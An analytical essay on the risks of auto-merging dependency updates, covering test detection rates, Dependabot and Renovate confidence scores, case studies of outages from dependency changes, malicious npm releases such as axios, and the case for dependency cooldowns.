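- d is the chance that the build goes red when an update is broken.
- f is the chance of a false alarm, meaning that the build goes red although the update works.

A share b(1 − d) of all updates are broken but green, and a share (1 − b)(1 − f) work and are green. The probability that a green update is broken is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

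```
P(broken | green) = b(1 − d) / [ b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f) ]
```

Take b = 5%, d = 50% and f = 10%. These values are only illustrative, though d is close to the 47% that Hejderup and Gousios measured for faults in code that tests reach. The top of the fraction is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the bottom is 0.025 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.88. The result is 2.8%. For 300 proposed updates, roughly the average number per project in He and colleagues' sample, the expected numbers are:

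| | Green build | Red build | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken update | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Working update | 256.5 | 28.5 | 285 |
| Total | 264 | 36 | 300 |

A team that auto-merges every green build would merge seven or eight broken updates. The chance that an update is broken is 5% before the build runs and 2.8% after a green result. That reduction is useful, but a green build is much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

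Better tests reduce the number of broken merges in direct proportion. With b and f unchanged:

| Chance that the build catches a break (d) | Broken updates merged, out of 300 | Share of green updates that are broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 5.5% |
| 25% | 11.3 | 4.2% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 2.8% |
| 75% | 3.8 | 1.4% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.15 | 0.06% |

(The first share is slightly above 5% because false alarms remove some working updates from the green group.)

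The other two inputs have quite different effects. If b were 11.58%, as in *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild*, 6.8% of green updates would be broken, and the team would merge about 17 broken updates. Raising f from 10% to 30% increases the broken share of green updates only from 2.8% to 3.6% and doesn't change the number of broken merges, but people have to look into 57 more red builds.

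The percentage of merged updates that are broken can be misleading on its own. Suppose the team merged every update that Uppdatera did not flag, instead of relying on tests. Given Uppdatera's 74% detection rate for direct dependencies and its seven false alarms in 15 safe updates, 2.5% of merged updates would be broken, hardly better than before. But the number of broken updates merged would fall by about half, from 7.5 to 3.9. The percentage barely changes because the tool also holds back about 130 working updates, which someone would then have to review. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a broken merge does compared with the effort of a review. Hejderup and Gousios recommend combining tests with static analysis, which would catch more broken updates than either alone but would also raise more false alarms.

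The formula counts a misaligned button and a lost payment equally. It also uses a single d for every update, but a project may test its database library thoroughly and its email library hardly at all. In that case, the team would do better to estimate d separately for each important dependency. Finally, the formula applies only to accidental faults. An attacker who publishes a malicious release can make sure that everything the tests check still works, so d may be close to zero however good the tests are.

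### False alarms

In the worked example, 28.5 of the 36 red builds (79%) are false alarms. Working updates outnumber broken ones by so much that even a modest false alarm rate produces more red builds than the real breaks do.

In *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues (2023) analysed 93,196 issues in which the Greenkeeper bot reported that a new release had broken a build. After opening an issue, Greenkeeper usually tried going back to the previous version, which should have fixed the build if the new release had caused the failure. The build still failed more than two-thirds of the time, which suggests that the new release was often not the cause.

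The researchers looked into a sample of these failures and found many causes that had nothing to do with the update, such as wrongly configured test machines. In a project without a lockfile, another package released around the same time could also have caused the failure. Developers commented on only 9.3% of the issues, but about one in five of those comments called the issue a false alarm. Some reported that the build had timed out, or that the tests passed when rerun with no changes. Developers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code.

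Flaky tests are a problem for researchers as well. Reyes and colleagues reproduced 628 apparently breaking updates, then discarded 42 because of flaky tests and another 15 because the build system's configuration caused the failure.

If a team merges only green builds, a false alarm can't by itself cause a bad merge. The risk is that developers who see many false alarms get used to ignoring failed checks. Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan (2024), in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management*, found that developers merged 28% of the Dependabot pull requests whose CI had failed. Many of them probably knew that the update hadn't caused the failure and were right to merge. But a developer with this habit may also ignore a check that has caught a real fault, which would make the effective value of d lower than the tests alone would give.

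Going back to the old version, as Greenkeeper attempted to do, can help sort red builds. If the build also fails with the old version, the update is probably not to blame. This check takes one more CI run and no human attention. Flaky tests may happen to fail on the new version and pass on the old one, so it helps to repeat both runs.

### Dependabot's compatibility score

A project with weak tests might learn something from other projects that have already tried the same update. Dependabot's compatibility score, which appears as a badge on its pull requests, is based on this idea. For each update, the score is the percentage of CI runs on Dependabot's pull requests that passed across many repositories. It counts only projects that have CI and whose tests were passing beforehand. If 47 out of 50 runs passed, the badge shows 94%. With fewer than five results, it shows "unknown".

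In practice, Dependabot's compatibility score is nearly always "unknown". A study by He and colleagues found a known score on only 3.4% of the Dependabot pull requests in their sample, and for only 0.5% of the version pairs (the version a project is moving from and the one it is moving to). Even among popular packages, most pairs had no score. The score was missing for 98.5% of 1,629 version pairs from 20 npm packages that each had more than a million downloads a week.

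Part of the reason is that Dependabot keeps separate results for every version pair. Suppose 12 projects update a library to version 2.5, four of them from 2.4, four from 2.3 and four from 2.2. Dependabot has 12 results for the new release, but no version pair reaches the minimum of five. But He and colleagues also found pairs with plenty of CI results and no score, so this can't be the whole explanation. When they asked Dependabot's maintainers about it, the maintainers replied that the information was confidential.

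Rombaut and colleagues obtained 618,045 score records from Dependabot and found that 83% had fewer than the five results needed for a score. In the smaller set they matched to pull requests, 57% had enough, far more than He and colleagues found. The records Rombaut and colleagues used cover only version pairs with at least one result, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

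A score can also look more certain than it is. Five passes out of five appear as 100% and 99 out of 100 appear as 99%, but the second is much better evidence. A release that breaks one project in five would pass its first five runs about a third of the time. Rombaut and colleagues calculated a 90% confidence interval for each score with at least five results, and for half of them the interval extended more than 15 percentage points from the score. They recommend showing this uncertainty on the badge.

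The results that go into the score also vary in quality. About 11% of the checks that Rombaut and colleagues collected, such as jobs that label the pull request, did not test compatibility. Updates with only such checks made up just 1% of those that counted towards scores, but 94% of them passed, compared with 88% of updates where at least one check built the software. More importantly, many of the projects contributing results have the same gaps in their tests as the project using the score, so the delivery-date library would score 100% if none of the contributing projects' tests covered public holidays.

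Pooling does help when a few projects have tests that the others lack, but the signal can then be very faint. Suppose a release breaks a function that one project in 20 uses, and half of those projects have tests that notice. If 10% of builds fail for unrelated reasons, the break lowers the expected score from 90% to just under 88%. With 100 results, chance alone typically moves the score by about three points, so users couldn't detect the break from the badge. Dependabot only counts projects whose tests passed beforehand, which removes some of this noise but not random failures from flaky tests. A break that affects most users would be obvious after a handful of results.

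He et al. found that developers merged 30% of pull requests with a score below 80%, compared with 80% of those with a score of 100%. Low scores may have put developers off, but an update that fails in many projects is also likely to fail in theirs. Respondents to the survey were divided on whether the scores were useful, and the most common answer was neutral. One regular Dependabot user hadn't known the scores existed.

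Rombaut and colleagues suggest pooling results more broadly. If Dependabot combined all updates to the same new version from starting versions with the same major number, 68% of their records would have at least five results, instead of 17%. The scores would be less precise, because moving from 2.1 to 2.5 involves more changes than moving from 2.4. They also tried to predict which pull requests developers would merge. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the existing score alone reached 0.62. Adding the broader scores and the project's own history of passing and merging Dependabot's updates raised this to 0.78. But this only predicts what developers do, and a project that merges every update would be very predictable even if the updates were no safer.

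### Renovate's Merge Confidence

Renovate has a similar feature, *Merge Confidence*, which uses more inputs and shows four badges on each pull request. "Age" shows how old the release is. "Adoption" shows the percentage of the package's Renovate users who are on the new release. "Passing" shows the percentage of updates whose tests passed, and "Confidence" is an overall rating based on the other three.

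Adoption figures can reflect production problems that the compatibility score misses. If a release passes everyone's tests but causes trouble in production, some teams will revert and others will delay updating, which could keep adoption low. But adoption can also be low because the release is new or because few people have got round to updating, and high adoption may only mean that many teams merged the release automatically without looking at it.

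These figures come from Mend, the security company behind Renovate. Mend says the metrics use only anonymised data from its own service, so they reflect the projects that use it. The company gathers test results from open-source repositories that have made the same upgrade and works out how many passed, according to its *Merge Confidence Workflows*. Customers need a paid plan to set rules based on the rating, such as merging only high-confidence updates.

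The rating definitions are fairly loose. Mend's *Configure your repository scan to use Smart Merge Control* defines high confidence as a combination of age, adoption and passing tests that implies a "very low chance of breaking changes". Very high confidence requires either high adoption or a very high passing score. Neither definition gives a number for that chance, so a team can't use either rating as a value for b in the formula.

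When it launched the feature, Mend claimed that pooled data provide far more clarity about a release than a single project's tests, "even with great test coverage". This is plausible for a release that breaks many of its users, because some project in the pool will have tests that catch the fault. It is less convincing for a fault that affects only an unusual use of a library, where one project's own well-chosen test is better evidence than many passing builds elsewhere. Testing the claim would require following highly rated updates after they merged and counting how many later caused problems, including problems that no test caught.

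Merge Confidence and the compatibility score are also least informative on the day a release comes out, because hardly anyone has installed it yet. If a bot proposes the new version immediately, the project's own tests are almost the only evidence for deciding whether to merge it.

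## What has broken when dependency changes passed their checks?

Spotify has described an automated dependency upgrade that passed its checks and then failed in front of users. The company runs nearly 3,000 production services and uses a system called Fleet Management to change many of them at once. Before Fleet Management, one Java runtime upgrade took eight months and about 2,000 semi-automated pull requests, according to *Fleet Management at Spotify (Part 1)*.

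Dependabot proposes updates project by project, but Spotify keeps a central list of versions for its commonly used Java libraries. Whenever an engineer proposes a new version for the list, tests check that all the listed libraries still work with each other. *Fleet Management at Spotify (Part 3)* presents this as an advantage over Dependabot, because services can upgrade many libraries together without each team working out which versions are compatible.

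In 2026, a dependency upgrade at Spotify passed its safety checks but failed in production and affected end users. Tyson Singer, the company's head of technology and platforms, reported the failure in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026). Spotify's Fleet Management makes large-scale changes every day, and the vast majority merge automatically after passing these checks. Spotify is responding by strengthening its safeguards, expanding its capacity to roll changes back and scheduling automated changes for the owning team's working hours.

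Stronger safeguards may stop more faulty upgrades from merging. The other two measures limit the damage when one gets through. An upgrade that fails at 11 a.m. does less harm than one that fails at 3 a.m., because the people who know the service are already at work. However, some changes then have to wait until the next working day.

Singer describes the failure in only one sentence. He doesn't name the dependency or say when the upgrade failed, how long the problem lasted, how many users it affected or what the checks missed. The upgrade probably merged automatically, but he doesn't confirm that or say whether a fixed script or Spotify's coding agent, Honk, wrote it. Other organisations have published more detail about how their failures happened.

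### Differences between the test machines and production

Open Build Service is openSUSE's software for building Linux packages. In May 2022 its main public server went offline for 20 minutes after the team merged and deployed a new version of strscan, a small Ruby library for reading text. Open Build Service's *Post-Mortem* (2022) explains the fault.

Ruby came with its own copy of strscan, version 3.0.1, and the update added version 3.0.2 to the project. Bundler, which loads a Ruby project's packages, also needs strscan and had already loaded Ruby's copy when it found that the project required the newer one. Ruby can't load two versions of the same package at once, so the application didn't start.

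CI did not catch the fault because the test machines installed packages in a folder inside the project, while the production server used a system folder. The team concluded that this difference apparently changed the order in which Ruby loaded packages. More tests would not have helped, since they would have run on machines where the application started normally. The developers went back to the old version of strscan and planned to make the test and production machines more alike.

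Open Build Service doesn't say who proposed or approved the update. The project was using an update bot called Depfu at the time, and openSUSE's *Update strong_migrations to version 1.0.0* (2022) records a Depfu commit from six weeks earlier, so a bot may have proposed the strscan update too. But a developer merged a later Depfu update by hand, according to openSUSE's *Update capybara to version 3.39.2* (2023), so the project didn't automate every merge.

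Buildkite, which sells a CI service, had a similar outage in March 2021. A commit changed the source of a plugin for puma, the web server Buildkite uses, from a published package to a git repository. Combined with one of puma's start-up options, this stopped the server from starting in production. Buildkite's *timing out* (2021) says the commit had passed the automated tests, which started puma in a way that didn't trigger the fault. The report doesn't mention a bot or a reviewer. An update bot probably didn't write the commit, because bots normally change a package's version, not its source.

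Both applications failed before any of their own functions could run. Dependency coverage hardly matters for faults like these, and d, the chance that the build catches a break, can be zero even with excellent tests. Starting the new version once on a machine set up exactly like production would probably have caught both faults. After its outage, Buildkite began changing its deployment process to check that new servers are healthy and roll back automatically if they aren't.

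### An update to one service that broke another product

In 2026 a dependency change meant for one of Buffer's backend services broke Publish, the product its customers use to write and schedule social media posts. Buffer keeps many services and products in a single repository, called a monorepo, where they share one lockfile, and the change rewrote that lockfile. Publish was stuck on its loading screen for about 25 minutes, according to Buffer's status page.

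A shared lockfile can spread a change from one part of a repository to another because the package manager chooses versions for the whole repository. Suppose a backend service and a web page both accept any 2.x version of a date library, and the lockfile holds both at 2.3. If an update to the service causes the package manager to recalculate all the versions, it may choose 2.9 for both. The web page then gets a new version of the date library, although nobody meant to change the page.

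Buffer doesn't say whether a bot proposed the change, whether anyone approved it or which tests ran. The backend services stayed healthy throughout, so tests that covered only the backend could easily have passed. A merge queue would have helped only if its tests also loaded Publish.

Buffer now advises its developers to look more closely when a small change alters thousands of lines in the lockfile. This is sensible for changes that people write, but harder to apply to bots' changes, since even a legitimate update can alter hundreds of lines. A more selective automatic rule could hold an update for review only if the lockfile also changes packages that the updated package does not depend on. In the date library example, that rule would hold the update if the intended change was only a new payment library.

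### Releases that skip the merge

On 4 June 2026, Copilot code review, GitHub's AI feature for reviewing pull requests, failed for an hour and 25 minutes. The service automatically used the latest release of one of its dependencies, and a new release was incompatible with the service's environment. About 36,800 review requests failed, and the failure rate averaged 81.6% and peaked at 93.9%, according to GitHub's availability report for June 2026.

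The report does not describe a pull request, bot or approval for the new version. GitHub says the service picked it up "without sufficient compatibility validation". Many failed jobs kept running until they timed out, and the last of them cleared more than an hour after the failure rate had returned to normal.

This arrangement was weaker than the auto-merge that GitHub had declined to build into Dependabot, because auto-merge at least waits for the project's tests. A very simple test would probably have caught the fault. If each review failed independently of the others, one trial review would have had an 81.6% chance of exposing it, and two would have had about a 97% chance. GitHub has since pinned the dependency and is adding compatibility checks for future releases and shorter time limits so that broken jobs stop sooner.

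Problems in other unpinned systems have lasted much longer. Certainly is a certificate authority, an organisation that issues the certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Certificate authorities have to run test websites, and two of Certainly's served expired certificates for 23 days from 8 June 2026. Certainly (2026) traced this to a breaking change in an unpinned dependency that it used to obtain the certificates. A monitoring mistake had also suppressed the alert that should have revealed the problem. The harm was small because only test sites were affected, but a project that accepts new releases without testing them relies heavily on its monitoring to catch failures.

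The faulty package may also be one the team never chose. WeTransfer, a file-sending service, couldn't start new machines because a module used by Ansible, its tool for setting up servers, had begun to require extra encryption libraries. Greenpeace's websites automatically picked up a new version of a PHP library that another package depended on, while some plugins still installed an older version. The mismatch crashed PHP in some situations, but developers noticed it on their development sites. Both organisations responded by pinning versions.

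Operating systems can update themselves in the same way. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of kernel.org, the home of the Linux kernel, recalls an automatic update that took all the organisation's systems offline. The servers applied a security package that needed a newer version of the logging program, but they didn't install that version with the package because it wasn't marked as a security update. The logging program froze, and so did everything that tried to write to the log. The administrators stopped automatic operating-system updates on all critical systems.

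A policy that auto-merges security updates and holds everything else could separate two releases in the same way if the packages don't declare that they need each other. It's reasonable to merge security fixes first because they're urgent, but the tests still need to run with the exact combination of versions that will reach production.

Heroku, a company that hosts other companies' applications, had a much longer outage in June 2025. Its *Summary of June 10 Outage* attributes the outage to an automated process that made unplanned changes to its production systems. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer (2025) identifies the change as an automatic update to Ubuntu, the operating system, and says Heroku took 11 hours to isolate the cause and 23 hours to resolve the outage. Open Build Service found its conflicting versions of strscan eight minutes after starting the deployment. Heroku's systems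 are much larger, and the company also blames gaps in its own tools. But one would expect part of the difference when a change is made without a commit or a planned deployment, because engineers first have to discover that anything has changed.

### An update that didn't update anything

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has an update bot called LibUp that runs npm's built-in repair command to fix vulnerable JavaScript packages. The bot then writes a commit message based on the changes and pushes the commit to Wikimedia's code-review system "to pass through CI and be merged". In *Fixing npm security issues immediately in MediaWiki projects*, legoktm (2020) was uneasy that this meant "basically blindly trusting" the responses from npm's server.

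In a later discussion on Wikimedia's issue tracker, developers found several faulty LibUp commits. The commits were supposed to update the y18n package but left its version unchanged and removed the web address from which npm downloads it. One developer explained that the npm service LibUp relied on was sometimes buggy. The affected repositories had also disappeared from Wikimedia's list of vulnerable projects, and a developer asked whether they were actually fixed. The developers closed the issue because nothing seemed to have gone wrong.

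A bot wrote these commits, but it isn't clear whether a person approved them. CI was unlikely to catch the fault, because a project normally keeps passing its tests when a library's version stays the same. Someone reading the change could have noticed that the version number was supposed to change and didn't. A program could also check this by comparing the version named in the commit message with the one in the lockfile.

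### When a rollback doesn't work

Teams often accept the risk of auto-merge because they can revert a bad update, but that depends on how quickly the old version returns to production. At Buildkite, it took a long time. An automatic alert reached the team within three minutes, and 24 minutes into the outage the company announced that it had identified and rolled back the broken commit. But the rollback reached only some of the servers. The others kept trying to start the faulty version, which put the system under heavy load. The engineers attributed the load to requests that had built up during the outage and added servers beyond their usual limit, which didn't help. Service returned to normal after 71 minutes, when the last servers received a working version.

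When Buffer's developers first tried to undo their change, they restored the old lockfile, but changing only the lockfile didn't trigger a new build of Publish. The deployment left the broken version in place, and they had to deploy a second time. Reverts of dependency updates are especially likely to run into this problem, because the lockfile may be the only file that changes.

Open Build Service had the simplest recovery. A team member edited the version number in the lockfile directly on the production server and restarted it, and the alerts cleared a minute later. This worked because there was only one server and the engineers already knew which package had caused the problem. A company with thousands of services needs reliable automatic rollback, which is probably why Spotify is expanding its own.

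A team could test its rollback by merging a harmless patch update, reverting it, and checking that every server returns to the old version. This test would probably have revealed Buffer's missing build and Buildkite's uneven rollback, although a rollback may behave differently on servers that are already failing.

### How often do auto-merged updates fail?

The public record is too thin to say. Even the organisations that explain the technical fault well often leave out how the change came to be merged:

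| Incident | Who or what proposed the change? | Did a person approve it? | Did it pass its checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, 2026 | an automated system | unknown, probably not | yes |
| Open Build Service, 2022 | unknown | unknown | yes |
| Buildkite, 2021 | unknown | unknown | yes |
| Buffer, 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Copilot code review, 2026 | nobody, the service took the latest release | no approval described | GitHub calls the checks insufficient |
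| Wikimedia's LibUp | a bot | unknown | probably |

None of these accounts confirms that an automated update merged without human approval and then failed in production, though Spotify's comes closest. The cases are good evidence of what checks can miss, but they don't show whether auto-merge leads to more failures than human approval. A reviewer might well have approved the strscan update, for example, since nothing in the version number suggested that the production server would load packages in a different order.

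The number of public incidents is also a poor guide to the number of failures. Third-party tools had merged about 44,000 of the Dependabot pull requests in He and colleagues' sample. If 2.8% of those were broken, as in the illustrative calculation for green builds, that would be more than 1,200 broken merges. Only a handful of incidents have been published. The true rate may be much lower than 2.8%, or developers may have quietly reverted hundreds of bad updates, or never noticed them because they affected a feature that few people used.

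The incidents that organisations publish are not typical either. Companies write status reports when customers can't use a service, so the record contains many applications that failed to start. If a new version of a library slightly miscalculates a price, the service stays up and the company may never publish a report. Hejderup and Gousios found that tests often miss small faults like this. Yet wrong results are almost absent from the public incidents, probably because they are harder to notice and less embarrassing to leave unexplained.

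Certificate authorities' mistakes are much better documented because the authorities are expected to report them publicly. Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard* tracks these reports by category. In *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, Wilson (2026) reviewed 141 of them from two months and found that problems increasingly came from the design of automation rather than from manual errors. This expectation of public reporting is why Certainly published a full report about expired certificates on two test websites, while Spotify wrote one sentence about a failure that reached its users.

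Even with better reporting of failures, the failure rate would remain unknown unless organisations also published how many updates they merged. To judge auto-merge fairly, they would need to count failures separately for human-approved and automatically merged updates, and compare similar kinds of update. Otherwise auto-merge could look safer because teams use it for their least risky dependencies. Spotify merges automated changes every day and is well placed to collect these figures, but Singer's account doesn't include them.

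## Does waiting before adopting a new release make automatic merging safer?

Waiting a few days helps against malicious releases, because other people usually find and remove them within hours. It helps much less against malicious code that goes unnoticed for weeks, and there is little evidence that it stops ordinary bugs.

Malicious releases differ from accidental failures like those at Buffer and Buildkite because they are designed to go unnoticed. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account usually leaves the package working as before and adds malicious code. Suppose a new version of the online shop's delivery-date library still calculates every date correctly but also copies passwords from any machine that installs it. The shop's delivery test would still pass, and hardly anyone tests whether a date library steals passwords.

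Testing a new release can itself do harm, because CI has to install the release first, and ReversingLabs, a software security company, points out that installing it can be enough to run any malicious code in it. Build machines often hold the access tokens that a team uses to publish its own software, so the attacker may have them before anyone decides whether to merge. Using a fresh virtual machine for each run stops an infection from persisting, but doesn't protect tokens available during that run.

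### Three malicious releases

On 18 July 2025 an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of eslint-config-prettier, a package of settings for code-formatting tools. ReversingLabs dates the first to 15:51 GMT and says all were gone by 18:40, two hours and 49 minutes later. In at least one confirmed case within that time, at the bike-fleet company Dott, Dependabot opened a pull request for a malicious version and another bot approved and merged it.

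ReversingLabs also found 46 lockfiles on GitHub that listed one of the malicious versions, including one in a Microsoft project, but doesn't say how many of those entries came from automatic merges. StepSecurity, another security company, found that both Dependabot and Renovate had proposed the affected versions and that several repositories had merged them. Dependabot later moved Dott to a clean version, which repaired the lockfile but couldn't undo anything the malicious version had already done on a machine that installed it. ReversingLabs reports no specific damage at Dott, and the malicious code was designed for Windows, so it may have done nothing there.

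In September 2025 an attacker took over another npm account and published malicious versions of chalk (which colours terminal text), debug (which prints diagnostic messages) and around a dozen other packages. Together these packages have more than two billion downloads a week, according to GitHub. The malicious versions interfered with cryptocurrency payments in web browsers, which tests of coloured text would not check. npm removed them after roughly two hours, but Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* estimates that the code reached at least 10% of cloud environments in that time.

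The third package, axios, helps programs make web requests and has more than 83 million downloads a week. According to the maintainer's timeline, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list, the malicious version 1.14.1 appeared on 31 March 2026 at 00:21 UTC, and npm removed it at 03:15, two hours and 54 minutes later. On the same list, Straßberger (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, suggested that automatic updates might have run the malicious code on the test machines of Authelia, an open-source login server. He suspected that other projects with auto-merge had run it too, but he had not confirmed either.

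### What a cooldown changes

A cooldown, also called a minimum release age, is the time that must pass after a release is published before a bot proposes it or a package manager installs it. Suppose two projects use axios 1.14.0 and auto-merge patch updates. Both bots check for new versions every day at 02:00 UTC, but one has a three-day cooldown. The times of the attack below are real and the projects are invented:

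| Time (UTC) | Event | Bot without a cooldown | Bot with a three-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March, 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 | Not running | Not running |
| 31 March, 02:00 | Both bots check for updates | Opens a pull request, and CI installs 1.14.1 | Skips 1.14.1 because it is under two hours old |
| 31 March, 02:10 | The first project's tests pass | Auto-merges the update | Does nothing |
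| 31 March, 03:15 | npm removes 1.14.1 | The lockfile still lists the malicious version | The lockfile still lists 1.14.0 |
| 3 April, 02:00 | The three days have passed | The team may still be replacing its passwords and tokens | Finds no 1.14.1 to propose |

The second project could avoid the malicious release without better tests or a more careful reviewer, as long as someone else discovered the attack and npm removed the release before the three days were up.

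The first project was unlucky, because a bot that checks once a day at a random time has only about a 12% chance of running while a release like this is available. For a weekly check, the chance is about 1.7%. Checking less often therefore reduces the risk but doesn't replace a cooldown, since a weekly check can still pick up a release that is one minute old. If thousands of projects check daily, a 12% chance still gives an attacker many victims.

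The protection a cooldown gives also depends on which step it delays. Dependabot's cooldown delays the pull request, so CI doesn't install the release early. Renovate can mark an update branch as "pending" until the release is old enough. If CI runs on that branch in the meantime, the wait prevents an early merge but doesn't protect the test machine.

In Dependabot, a team can change the waiting period by adding a few lines to its configuration file:

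```yaml
    cooldown:
      default-days: 7
      semver-major-days: 30
      exclude: ["@our-company/*"]
```

Here most updates wait seven days and major versions wait 30. The team's own packages don't wait, because the team already knows who publishes them.

### Woodruff's count of past attacks

In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff argued for this practice in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, and Willison (2025) recommended it to his readers as a sensible strategy. Woodruff observed that attackers may spend weeks or months preparing, but people usually discover a malicious release within hours or days of publication. A project that waits longer will usually never install it.

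He supported this with a count of ten attacks, which insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, quotes in order to dispute his conclusion:

| How long the attack could reach new users | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Less than 7 days | 8 |
| 7 to 14 days | 1 |
| More than 14 days | 1 |

A seven-day cooldown would have blocked eight of the ten attacks, and a 14-day cooldown would have blocked nine. The one that a 14-day cooldown would have missed was probably the backdoor in xz, a compression tool, which took about five weeks to discover.

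Woodruff himself called the sample very small. Even if the ten attacks were a random selection, the true share lasting less than a week could be anywhere from about half to more than nine in ten. The selection wasn't random, because a list of known attacks includes only those that somebody discovered, and the ones that take longest to discover are the most likely to be missing.

GitHub chose a shorter wait, citing a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. The review concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out "the majority" of the short-lived malicious releases. It gives no exact number and doesn't say how many attacks lasted between three and seven days. Still, three days would have been long enough in all three cases above. Datadog Security Labs calculates that even a one-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious axios versions.

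OpenAI's experience also supports waiting. In March 2026 an automated workflow that the company used in signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version of axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) lists the lack of a minimum release age among the causes. The company then began setting one across its machines. In May, before it had finished, malicious code in the TanStack packages reached two employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), neither device had the new settings, which would have prevented the download. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many protected devices tried to download the malicious package and were stopped.

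### From an optional setting to a default

Cooldowns began as a way to avoid broken builds. Renovate introduced one, called stabilityDays, in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of its release. A withdrawal could break the build of a project that had already adopted the package. Depfu added a similar delay the same year to reduce the number of pull requests. Tanaka and colleagues explain that security became the main reason only in 2025, when more tools began to offer the feature.

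Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, traces how it spread. This table covers the two main bots and the package managers for JavaScript (pnpm and npm), Ruby (Bundler) and Rust (Cargo):

| Tool | Name of the setting | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Renovate | minimumReleaseAge | 2019, as stabilityDays |
| Dependabot | cooldown | July 2025 |
| pnpm | minimumReleaseAge | September 2025 |
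| npm | min-release-age | February 2026 |
| Bundler | cooldown | June 2026 |
| Cargo | min-publish-age | August 2026, in experimental form |

Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had themselves turned on Dependabot's waiting period by the end of April 2026, and most settings used seven days. Among the 92 projects whose reasons they could identify, 83 mentioned security. At least 43 had acted on a warning from an automatic checker such as zizmor.

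Projects with auto-merge have the most to gain from a cooldown, but based on the study's figures, only about 13% of the repositories that had used GitHub's own auto-merge function on Dependabot's pull requests had set one.

On 14 July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot's version updates, though teams can change the wait or opt out (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). In a longer post, GitHub describes three days as long enough to avoid most short-lived attacks without delaying updates more than necessary. Carlin Cherry, who wrote that post, also sees three days as an emerging consensus, according to InfoQ (2026). Renovate's recommended settings already used three days for npm packages. But there is no single standard, and Snyk makes its automatic upgrades wait 21 days.

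The default partly addresses GitHub's old worry that auto-merge could spread malicious packages quickly. Repositories can still merge updates without human review, but Dependabot no longer offers routine updates in the first few hours after a release.

### Installations that bypass the bot

A cooldown in an update bot has no effect when a developer types an install command or a workflow fetches the latest version by itself, as OpenAI's did. Those installations need a cooldown in the package manager.

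Checking only the age of the updated package can also miss new releases of its transitive dependencies. Suppose a bot proposes a ten-day-old release of a calendar library, which accepts any 2.x version of a time-zone library. If an attacker published version 2.4 of the time-zone library an hour ago, regenerating the lockfile could bring it in. pnpm and Bundler prevent this by applying their cooldowns to transitive dependencies too.

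The setting can also fail without anyone noticing. One repository in Tanaka and colleagues' data had `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so Dependabot applied no delay. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions another case in which an old version of pnpm ignored the setting. The latest major versions of npm and pnpm report an error for settings they don't recognise.

### Why security updates don't wait

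Dependabot's cooldown doesn't apply to security updates, because once a vulnerability is public, attackers can look for projects that still have it. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* warns that this exemption works only if a repository has turned on security updates, along with the vulnerability alerts and dependency list they rely on. A team that sets a long cooldown without checking this could delay urgent fixes. The package manager's own cooldown could also block a fix, so Dependabot turns off the cooldowns in pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, when it prepares a security update. In Bundler, a developer can set the cooldown to zero for one installation. Cargo's design instead lets a developer request an exact version and records the choice in the lockfile.

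Exempting security updates from the cooldown creates a weakness. insanitybit raises the possibility that an attacker who controls a package might get a vulnerability recorded against the old version, so that projects rush to adopt the malicious new version as the fix. A cooldown with this exemption provides no good defense against that attack. A team could have a person review security updates while routine ones merge automatically after their wait. Security updates are a small share of Dependabot's pull requests, so this would add only modest work, but each fix would have to wait until someone was available.

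### If everyone waits, who finds the malicious release?

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns protect cautious users by letting careless ones get hacked first. If everyone waited three days, nobody would install the release early enough to expose an attack, and the whole community would discover it three days later.

Woodruff replied in a forum thread that carlana had opened about the essay. He accepted that cooldowns involve free-riding, but said that users free-ride on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly and can inspect a release without any user being hacked. He pointed to scanning companies' discovery of recent attacks on the packages Trivy and LiteLLM. The attack on axios also fits this account. Heffner reports in *patch fast let it bake* that the security company Socket flagged it within about six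 minutes, although the maintainer's timeline lists the first outside detections at around 01:00, some 40 minutes after publication. By then, people in the axios community, not just companies, were reporting the compromise.

Woodruff's reply is convincing for malware in popular packages, which these companies scan constantly. But everyone then depends on the companies continuing to publish what they find. Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every new release in a queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it before the public can install it. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and could alert a package's maintainers to a release that none of them made.

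This seems better than asking every project to configure its own delay, but the registry would have to run it and decide which urgent releases could skip the queue. npm has taken a smaller step by scanning new releases for malware at publication. Others have proposed phased rollouts, in which a release reaches only some users at first. One reply in the forum thread *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* objected that scanners can examine a release before any users install it.

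### Fixes that arrive later

Many bug fixes come as routine updates, so a cooldown leaves users with those bugs for a few more days. Some of these updates also fix unannounced vulnerabilities, which the exemption for security updates can't cover.

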